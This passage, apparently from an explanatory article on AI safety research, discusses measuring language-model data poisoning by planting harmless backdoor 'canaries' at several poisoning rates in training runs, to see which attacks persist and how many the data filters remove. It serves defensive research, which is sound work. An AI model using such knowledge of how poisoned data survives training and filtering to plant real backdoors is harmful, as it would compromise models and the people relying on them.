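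Mismatched estimates can therefore be too high or too low. A developer could measure both numbers for the same poison by planting harmless backdoors in a real training run. Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose planting such *canaries* at several poisoning rates to show which attacks last through all of training. If the developer added them to the raw crawl instead of the finished corpus, the same run would also show how many the filters remove.
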